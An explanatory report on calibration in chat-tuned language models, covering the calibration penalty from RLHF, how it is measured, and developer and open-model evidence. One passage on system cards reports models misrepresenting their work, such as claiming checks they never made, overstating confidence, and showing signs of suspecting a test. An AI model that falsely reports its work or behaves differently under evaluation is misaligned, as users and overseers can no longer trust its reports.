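# Whether chat-tuned language models have become less overconfident in later generations

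## What the calibration penalty is and how it is measured

A large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training. A model's calibration is how well its probabilities match its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, it is right on about 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%. In 2022 and 2023, developers reported that calibration was good after the first stage of training and worse after the tuning that produces a chat assistant. The calibration penalty is this loss of calibration, and the best-known example is a pair of plots for GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023.

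Several generations of chat models have come out since, and it is not obvious whether they still show the penalty. The answer matters to anyone who cannot check a model's output independently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one has lower confidence on its errors, only its users get a warning about the wrong 10%.

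### From base model to chat model

In pre-training, the model computes probabilities for the next token at each position in a very large body of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions in the same style.

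Chat tuning trains the base model to answer prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised tuning and still uses next-token prediction. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the model, and the team trained a separate reward model on 33,000 prompts to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the team adjusted the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Later recipes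 vary these steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for instance, trains on the human preferences without a separate reward model.

### Why next-token training rewards accurate probabilities

Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of two-option questions in which option B is right 60% of the time. If it puts probability *p* on B, its expected log loss is −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*). This loss is 0.98 at *p* = 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.67, at *p* = 0.6. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the general result that expected log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. A score with this property is called strictly proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) extends the result to text, where the best strategy is to match the true distribution at every token because the probability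 of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Training on a reward does not by itself keep a model's probabilities calibrated. Suppose the reward model scores answer B above answer A, and the language model chooses B with probability *p*. The expected reward is *p* times B's score plus (1 − *p*) times A's, so it keeps rising until *p* reaches 1, and nothing in the reward holds *p* at an intermediate value such as 60%. In practice, training rarely uses the reward alone. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, mixed pre-training updates into the reward training to limit losses on standard language tests. But the reward still clearly pushes the model towards overconfidence.

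Real training never reaches the exact minimum of the loss, so more argument is needed to show that an actual base model should be calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a short one. Let *A* be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Write *q*(*A*) for the total probability that the model puts on this set and *p*(*A*) for its true share. Now multiply the model's probabilities inside *A* by a factor *s* and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The expected loss becomes

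$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 - q(A) + s\,q(A)\bigr),$$

and its slope at *s* = 1 is *q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*). If the model puts too much weight on its favoured texts, the slope is positive, and a slightly smaller *s* would lower the loss. Training that proceeds by small improvements should find an adjustment this simple. The argument covers a single threshold, which makes it weaker than a guarantee of good calibration at every level of confidence, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

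Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the idea from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could reduce its loss by moving some probability away from its favourite answer on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, or re-mapping, of its confidence would reduce its loss. They assume that pre-training finds all the easy re-mappings, and have partial proofs of this. The theory also requires that the model can predict, before it produces the first token, how its own answers would be distributed. It gives no reason to expect calibration in models tuned by RLHF or DPO, though it does not rule it out.

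Training on log loss does not always produce good calibration. In a well-known study, Guo and colleagues found that deep image classifiers trained this way were badly overconfident. They attribute this to overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence, and the extra confidence is not justified on new images. A pre-training corpus is presumably too large for a language model to overfit in this way. The good calibration of base models is therefore an empirical finding that theory makes plausible but does not guarantee.

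### Four measures and a worked example

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, a model is calibrated if, among answers with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which groups answers into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few questions.

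Four numbers summarise such data. There are *n* answers. Answer *i* has confidence *c<sub>i</sub>*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Bin *B<sub>m</sub>* has accuracy acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*) and mean confidence conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*).

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

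$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Overconfidence gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, and RMS for root mean square. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 |

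The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The RMS error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.0025, or about 0.16. It exceeds the ECE because squaring gives the larger miss more weight. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60% they add 0.16 and 0.36. The sum over the 100 answers is 25, so the Brier score is 0.25. Mean confidence is 78% and accuracy is 64%, so the overconfidence gap is 0.14.

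ECE equals the gap here only because both bins err in the same direction. Suppose instead that the model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives 50 at 60% and gets 35 right. It is then overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, so the ECE is 0.10 but the gap is zero. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both numbers because ECE alone does not show the direction of the error.

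The Brier score has the advantages of being strictly proper and needing no bins, but it doesn't measure calibration alone. An appendix to *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, shows that the score equals the squared RMS calibration error plus a "refinement" term, the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the levels of confidence. In the worked example these terms are 0.025 and 0.225, so miscalibration accounts for only a tenth of the score. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that guessing at random among four options, with a stated confidence of 25% each time, scores 0.1875. Lower is better, so this beats the 0.25 of the model in the example, which is right 64% of the time. A change in Brier score from one release to the next is therefore weak evidence about calibration unless the two terms are separated.

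A model can have low calibration error but poor discrimination, meaning that its confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 64 of 100 questions and gives 64% confidence on every one has an ECE, RMS error and overconfidence gap of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 36 wrong answers. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The constant model scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the overconfident model in the table scores 0.58. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, so tuning can in principle make a model's calibration much worse without changing its discrimination.

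Two further choices affect the results, the first being how answers are grouped into bins. Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses twenty, and *AugMix* puts 100 predictions in each bin. Wide bins let opposite errors cancel. The ECE of the 50-and-50 example drops from 0.10 to zero if all its answers go into one bin. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, binning can hide error but cannot add any. With limited data, narrow bins add noise. In the extreme case of one answer per bin, a perfectly calibrated model with 70% confidence on every answer would have a measured ECE of about 0.42.

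The other choice is the question set. Michael and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people and call the hard-easy effect. When they asked models to guess a person's age at death to within a year, mean confidence was 34% and the true chance of success was about 10%. Calibration error therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, and it can fall just because accuracy rises while confidence stays the same.

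### Three readings of confidence

All four formulas take a confidence for each answer as given. Researchers obtain it in three ways.

Token-probability confidence comes from the model's output layer. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model assigns to the letter it chooses. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", which split its probability. Some researchers therefore show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True".

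Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions, collects it on a scale from 0% to 100% and scores it by RMS error. Anyone can collect it through a chat window, though the result depends on how the request is worded.

Answer frequency is the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses to each question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. This assumes that variation between samples reflects uncertainty about the answer. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a low temperature, almost any model will repeat the same answer, so its measured confidence will be high.

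These readings can give very different results for the same model on the same questions. Matta and colleagues applied all three to a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, using 1,500 short factual questions. The model was moderately miscalibrated by answer frequency, with an RMS error of 0.25, but severely miscalibrated by stated confidence and by the probability of "True", both with errors of at least 0.70. AUROC was 0.83 for answer frequency and below 0.60 for the other two.

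This disagreement can arise because token probabilities and stated percentages are different measures of confidence. Pre-training acts directly on token probabilities, so the argument from log loss applies to them. A model generates a stated percentage as it does any other text, and nothing forces that number to match the token probabilities. Chat tuning can move the two in different directions, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that in chat-tuned models stated confidence is sometimes the better calibrated of the two. The GPT-4 plots used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so a test of stated confidence in a 2026 model, however careful, cannot show whether the same loss of calibration still occurs.

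### The penalty and the level

"Less overconfident" can mean that chat models have a smaller calibration penalty or a lower level of overconfidence. The calibration penalty is a chat model's calibration error minus its base model's, on the same questions and with confidence measured the same way, so it isolates the effect of tuning. The level of overconfidence is the gap between a chat model's confidence and its accuracy. This is what users experience, and researchers can track it across releases without a base model.

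A chat model's calibration error and its calibration penalty can move in opposite directions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an older base model has an ECE of 0.10 and its chat version 0.20, while a newer base model has 0.02 and its chat version 0.15, with both chat versions overconfident throughout. The chat model's ECE has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15, but the penalty has grown from 0.10 to 0.13 because the base model's ECE fell by more. A penalty can also come from underconfidence in the chat model, since ECE counts that as error too.

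Measuring the penalty requires access to the base model. Developers of open models often release the base and chat versions together, but developers of closed models seldom let outsiders use the base version. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that closed developers often restrict access to token probabilities as well. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, outside researchers can therefore usually track only how overconfident the chat model is, mostly from its stated confidence. The penalty in these families is known only where the developer has published it.

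## What developers have published about their own models

Most of what developers have published about how RLHF affects their models' calibration comes from two tests, one by Anthropic in 2022 and one by OpenAI in 2023. Both compare base models with RLHF-tuned versions and measure confidence by the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. OpenAI found that calibration was clearly worse after tuning. Anthropic also found a loss, but a simple adjustment reversed most of it.

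### The GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration before and after post-training on the same subset of MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For every question, OpenAI took the probability that the model gave to each option, sorted these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. OpenAI calls the pre-trained model "highly calibrated" and writes in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The expected calibration error (ECE) values that people usually quote from the plots are 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after, but OpenAI gives neither number in the text or the caption.

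The plots count all four letters, whereas many other studies count only the letter the model chooses. Counting all four can halve the measured error. Suppose a chat model puts 97% on its chosen letter and 1% on each of the others, and its choice is right 80% of the time. Its confidence in the chosen letter is 0.17 too high. The other three letters share the remaining 20% of right answers, so each is correct 6.7% of the time and the model's 1% is about 0.057 too low. The average error over the four letters is 0.085, half the error on the chosen letter. The same halving applies whenever there are four options and errors within a bin do not cancel, because any excess on the chosen letter equals the total shortfall on the other three. If OpenAI computed its ECE from all four letters, 0.074 would correspond to roughly 0.15 on chosen answers alone, and a reader who compared 0.074 with an ECE from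 a later paper that counts only chosen answers would underestimate GPT-4's error.

GPT-4's calibration more likely worsened after post-training because its confidence rose than because its accuracy fell. On multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, the base model scored 73.7% on average and the RLHF model 74.0%. These were not the questions used in the calibration plots, but the scores give no sign that post-training reduced the model's knowledge. OpenAI reports that even as calibration worsened, RLHF greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids popular falsehoods, though it did not check whether the RLHF data contained any of the test's questions.

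The figure is narrow evidence because it covers one model on part of one multiple-choice test and doesn't include stated confidence, the only kind most users see. It also compares GPT-4 only before and after post-training, which combined RLHF with extra rewards from classifiers that checked, for example, whether the model refused harmful requests properly. The plots cannot show which part of this process harmed calibration, or whether a lighter version would have harmed it less.

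### Anthropic's temperature test

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Most of the paper is about base models, the largest of which were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

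This good calibration depended on the models seeing lettered options before answering. When the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The size of a calibration penalty therefore depends partly on how well the question format suits the base model. A test in a format that suits it poorly could find a small penalty simply because the base model was already badly calibrated.

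In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested versions of these models that Anthropic had tuned by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The tuned models looked very miscalibrated, which did not surprise them because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the behaviour that gets the most reward. But adjusting the probabilities with a single setting, a temperature of 2.5, removed most of the miscalibration on three different evaluations.

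The adjustment works on the model's logits, the raw scores that its output layer gives to each possible token. To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Temperature adds one step at the start, which is to divide every logit by the same number *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of option *i*. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. A higher *T* shrinks the differences between logits, which makes the probabilities more even. The table shows an example using an invented question with four options.

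| Option | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Logit divided by 2.5 | Probability at *T* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 91.3% | 2.0 | 61.0% |
| B | 2.5 | 7.5% | 1.0 | 22.5% |
| C | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 8.3% |
| D | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 8.3% |

The model still ranks A first, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its confidence has dropped from 91% to 61%. Conversely, if a base model started with the probabilities in the last column and tuning multiplied all its logits by 2.5, the result would be the overconfident model in the third column, and dividing by 2.5 would recover the base model exactly. Kadavath and colleagues mention a result consistent with this from earlier work on gender bias, in which Anthropic's RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

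The success of the repair suggests that RLHF had compressed the information in the model's confidence without destroying it. Temperature is a single number applied to every question, so it cannot add information about which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a tuned model answers two groups of two-option questions, giving 99% confidence on the first group, where it is right 86% of the time, and 90% on the second, where it is right 71% of the time. A temperature of 2.5 turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%, which corrects both groups. This works only because the model was already less confident on the group where it made more mistakes. If it had given 99% on both groups, any temperature would have assigned them the same new confidence, which could not match both 86% and 71%.

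The calibration curves that Kadavath and colleagues plotted are better evidence for this conclusion than a low ECE after rescaling, because they show whether accuracy still rises with confidence across the range. A low ECE alone would not be enough, since a model with the same confidence on every question can also reach zero. The evidence is also stronger because one temperature worked on all three evaluations, whereas a separate temperature for each could have been fitted to the quirks of that test.

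The experiment covered only one tuning recipe, though, on models that are small by current standards. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature cannot repair. In the two-group example, this would happen if further training raised confidence on the harder group to 99% as well. The model's probabilities would then no longer differ between the groups, and correcting them would require new information about where the model makes mistakes.

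Later work on other models suggests that a single temperature can remove much of the error in a tuned model's probabilities, but probably not all of it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that temperature scaling improved the calibration of DPO-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), but further training aimed at calibration reached a lower ECE. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that the probabilities GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

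In the GPT-4 figure, OpenAI plotted the post-trained model without rescaling its probabilities, so some of the loss of calibration may be the kind of compression that Anthropic could reverse. If so, someone with access to the logits could recover useful confidence estimates from the chat model, but rescaling would not help an ordinary user because it leaves the wording of the answers just as confident.

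### Reports and system cards since GPT-4

Developers now publish a technical report or system card with most major releases, and these documents would be the natural place to repeat OpenAI's comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine of them, those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine give results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reports calibration.

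The review is illustrative, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Their sample covers only documents that accompany a model, and it leaves out GPT-4.5, o3, the original GPT-5 and every Claude Opus model. OpenAI has published calibration plots with SimpleQA, its benchmark of short factual questions, but those plots use stated confidence and answer frequency, and they show chat models without their base versions. For some of the open models on the list, outside researchers can compare the calibration of the chat and base versions.

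Developers could fill this gap with little technical difficulty. Most of the benchmarks in these reports use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code, so answers are already marked right or wrong, and a developer would only have to add the model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the omission to convention.

It is hard to infer anything about the models from this lack of published results. A developer may have found a large loss of calibration and chosen not to publish it, or may never have looked for one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that standard training will keep degrading calibration as long as nobody measures it. This is plausible, but their position paper contains no new experiments, and its evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration comes from the GPT-4 report. That report cannot show that models released three years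 later have the same problem.

Developers do report how often their models make factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test based on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a gain in accuracy, but it reduces overconfidence only if the model's confidence rose by less than its accuracy. A model that goes from 60% right at 80% confidence to 75% right at 95% confidence makes fewer errors, but its overconfidence gap is still 20 percentage points.

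Another test in the same card measures something closer to overconfidence. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had both models produce a new final turn for each, and used an automated monitor to flag bad behaviour. The milder flags, which include overstating confidence and claiming success too readily, appeared on 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.62% for Astra. OpenAI lists concealed uncertainty among the categories that declined. On separate coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as a model claiming to have checked work when it had not, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting.

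These figures suggest that Astra is more candid about its work than Sol, but they do not measure calibration. The 19.46% and 13.62% combine many kinds of behaviour, and the monitor did not compare confidence with success rates. In its reasoning, Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test on 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

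Anthropic's recent system cards also cover honesty as a separate topic. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on factual questions and on questions with false premises, and added a test of factual honesty in several languages for Opus 4.6. Such tests can show that a model gives fewer wrong answers or rejects more false premises, but they measure calibration only if they also record how confident the model was.

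A fair repeat of the GPT-4 comparison on a current model would need a different measure of confidence, such as how often the model gives the same answer over repeated attempts, and would have to apply it to the base model too. OpenAI now uses reinforcement learning to train its models to write out long reasoning before they answer. By the time such a model answers a multiple-choice question, its reasoning has usually settled on one letter, so the probability of that letter will probably be close to 100% however uncertain the model was at the start. These models have also presumably had much more reinforcement learning than Anthropic's 2022 models, which is the situation Kadavath and colleagues warned about.

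## Base and chat versions of the same open models compared

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the calibration of base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, each in a smaller and a larger size. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, after GPT-4, but are no longer the newest. All six chat versions were worse calibrated than their base versions, most of them by a wide margin.

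### Six pairs on MMLU

The team tested the models on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that OpenAI used for GPT-4. They gave each base model a plain text prompt, then tested the tuned version with nearly the same prompt and again with the question in its chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only with chat templates, so they could not separate the effect of tuning from that of the template. Confidence means the probability of the answer letter, and the ECE uses ten bins of equal width. The penalties in the last column come from the unrounded figures.

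| Model | Accuracy, base to chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% to 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% to 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% to 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% to 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% to 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.360 |
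| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% to 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.143 |

The mean penalty is 0.158. The chat version was more accurate than the base version in every pair, by 1.5 to 8.7 percentage points, so lost knowledge cannot explain the penalty. Confidence rose by more than accuracy did.

Tuning alone accounts for 0.131 of the mean penalty and the template for the other 0.027, but the split varies widely between models. The template contributes roughly half of the penalty in the two Llama models and almost none in Qwen3 4B. A test that used only plain prompts would therefore miss about half of the Llama models' penalty in the format people use.

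Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report their sample size, but 15 of their 18 accuracy figures are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that they used 285 questions, or five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, random variation alone would give a perfectly calibrated model a measured ECE of roughly 0.05. Most of the base models may therefore be better calibrated than the table suggests, and the true penalties slightly larger. The difference between the two Llama penalties could also be due to chance, but the penalties of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B are too large for chance to explain.

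### How accuracy limits the penalty

In each family, the larger model has the smaller penalty. This does not necessarily mean larger models are more cautious after tuning. If a model assigns 100% confidence to every answer it chooses, its ECE equals its error rate, so a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. The chat version of Gemma 3 27B is close to that limit, with an error rate of 25.5% and an ECE of 0.245, which means it assigns almost 100% confidence to nearly every answer.

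Dividing each chat model's ECE by its error rate removes most of this effect. The ratio is 0.54 for the smaller Llama model and 0.53 for the larger, 0.89 and 0.82 for Qwen3, and 1.01 and 0.96 for Gemma 3. It changes little with size but differs greatly between families. Comparisons between releases have the same problem, because higher accuracy alone lowers an overconfident model's ECE.

This calculation assumes that the ECE covers only the letter the model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four letters, as OpenAI did, but their results don't fit that description. They report a Brier score of 0.416 for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, which has an accuracy of 58.1%. If the score were averaged over four letters, each correct answer could contribute at most 0.25 and each wrong answer at most 0.5, so the total could not exceed about 0.35. If only the chosen letter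 were scored, a model that always gave it 100% would get 0.419 at the same accuracy. This is very close to the reported value, so the published figures probably cover only the chosen letters.

### Comparison with GPT-4

The ECE values usually quoted for GPT-4 give a penalty of 0.067, and five of the six open models have a larger one. The figures are not directly comparable, however, because OpenAI's plots cover all four answer letters rather than only the chosen one, which roughly halves the error. Measured on chosen letters alone, GPT-4's penalty could be about 0.13, a little below the open models' mean of 0.158.

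GPT-4 was also more accurate on MMLU than most of these models, which left it less room for overconfidence, and the two teams probably used different questions and prompts. The comparison shows that the penalty was still present in open models released one to two years later, but these differences make it impossible to tell whether it has grown or shrunk since 2023.

### Stated confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other measures: the probability of "true", a stated percentage, and a choice of one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The chat version had a higher ECE than its base model in all 18 comparisons, by a mean of 0.19 for the probability of "true", 0.22 for percentages and 0.16 for phrases. The base models also had high ECE, with a mean of 0.39 for percentages, so the good calibration of base models does not extend to the confidence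 they state.

These errors are so large partly because of how the test works. The model had to rate all four options of each question separately, as if each were the answer. Only one option is right, so a calibrated model's four ratings should add up to about 100%. When the options were presented as the chat model's own answers, its ratings added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the measure. The highest total is an average of 79% per option, when only 25% of the options are right. The test therefore measures a model's confidence in any answer attributed to it, including answers it would not have chosen. Its results are not comparable with those of tests that measure a model's confidence in the answer it gave.

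Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, instead asked models how confident they were of answering a question correctly, without having them answer it. Across four question sets, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 45% to 52% and the base version of Qwen2.5 7B averaged 60% to 67%. The chat versions of both averaged about 88%. Another set of runs put base Llama at only 19% to 24%, so the base figures are not very stable, but all are well below 88%.

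Mean confidence can rise without a loss of calibration if accuracy rises with it. To match this increase, accuracy would have had to rise by more than 20 percentage points, but tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by only six points in the MMLU test above.

Miao and Ungar also looked inside the models for information about accuracy. In base Qwen2.5 7B, a linear function of the model's internal activations predicted how often it would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. A similar function predicted the model's stated confidence, but the two relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations. The model therefore had usable information about its errors that its stated percentages did not reflect.

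The pattern behind stated confidence also partly remains after tuning. Miao and Ungar could move the average stated confidence of the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B anywhere between 39% and 99% by adding or subtracting a pattern taken from the base model. If the information about accuracy also remains, a chat model's overconfidence may be partly a failure to report that information, which would be easier to fix than a lack of it.

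### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that a chat model is more confident in an answer simply because it appears as the model's own. They placed the same answer to the same question in either the assistant's reply or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's reply, on average by 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 by percentages and 27 by phrases. They call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result.

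Their explanation is that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in that answer. Wording may also matter, because the prompts used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

The finding suggests the simple correction of presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. The table gives the mean ECE over the six models and how much of the gap between base and chat versions this correction closes.

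| Measure | Base model | Chat model, answer shown as its own | Chat model, answer shown as the user's | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 51% |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 83% |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | More than all |

The averages hide large differences between models. For percentages, reframing cut Qwen3 30B's ECE from 0.676 to 0.329 but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 0.414 to 0.394.

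Reframing lowers the confidence of chat models, but on average it does not make their ratings very informative. Their mean Brier score was 0.208 for the probability of "true" and 0.352 for percentages, both worse than the 0.188 for a constant rating of 25%. The score for phrases was 0.181, which is barely better than the constant rating.

The benefit in ordinary use may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the bias was most visible for wrong options that a chat model would rarely choose itself. The model rated these options close to 0% when the user offered them but as high as 60% when they appeared as its own answer.

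Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same bias in tests without answer options. On school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU, the mean ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 higher for answers shown as the model's own. But on the mathematics problems, the difference was 0.02 or less for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B.

GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was also 0.08 to 0.11 higher for the model's own answers. This is evidence that a recent closed model shares the bias, but it does not measure GPT-5.2's calibration penalty.

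### Calibration over the meaning of answers

Nakkiran and colleagues had models write their own answers, a more natural task than rating answers supplied by someone else. They measured confidence by how often a model gave the same answer in 50 attempts. They ran more than 650 tests on base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The question sets included two on mathematics and two of factual questions.

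Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, including models with less than a billion parameters. Many tuned models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident. The worse calibration of tuned models therefore also appears in short written answers, not only in answer letters or percentages. In one set of three models built on Mistral 7B, the version tuned by imitation alone stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version with further DPO training did not.

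Written reasoning complicates the comparison. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the 50 attempts. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident there, but overconfident on competition-level problems. A test on easy mathematics could therefore find only a small calibration penalty from tuning because both models are underconfident.

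Nakkiran and colleagues also plotted calibration error against accuracy across all their models. Among the overconfident models, they saw little relation between the two, except that calibration error cannot exceed the error rate. This agrees with the MMLU results above, where size made little difference after accounting for accuracy, and it gives no reason to expect the penalty to disappear on its own as models become more capable.

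Tuning recipes other than Meta's also produce overconfidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports it in several versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B tuned by outside groups, including the Allen Institute for AI.

One result points partly the other way. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) measures how far a model's token probabilities are from the odds that a text implies, such as those of a random draw. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was closer than the base version on two of the three problem sets (0.40 against 0.55 and 0.48 against 0.53), but much further away on the third (0.43 against 0.17). On the two sets where the chat version did better, a random baseline was closer than both versions (0.27 and 0.29). The test also measures how well probabilities match the odds implied by a text, which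 is different from how well a model's confidence tracks whether its answers are correct.

### Successive releases within a family

No study seems to have measured the penalty in the same way across successive releases of one family, such as Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 or Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The six pairs on MMLU can't replace such a study. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are newer than Llama 3.1 and mostly have larger penalties, but they come from different developers, whose tuning methods may matter more than the release date.

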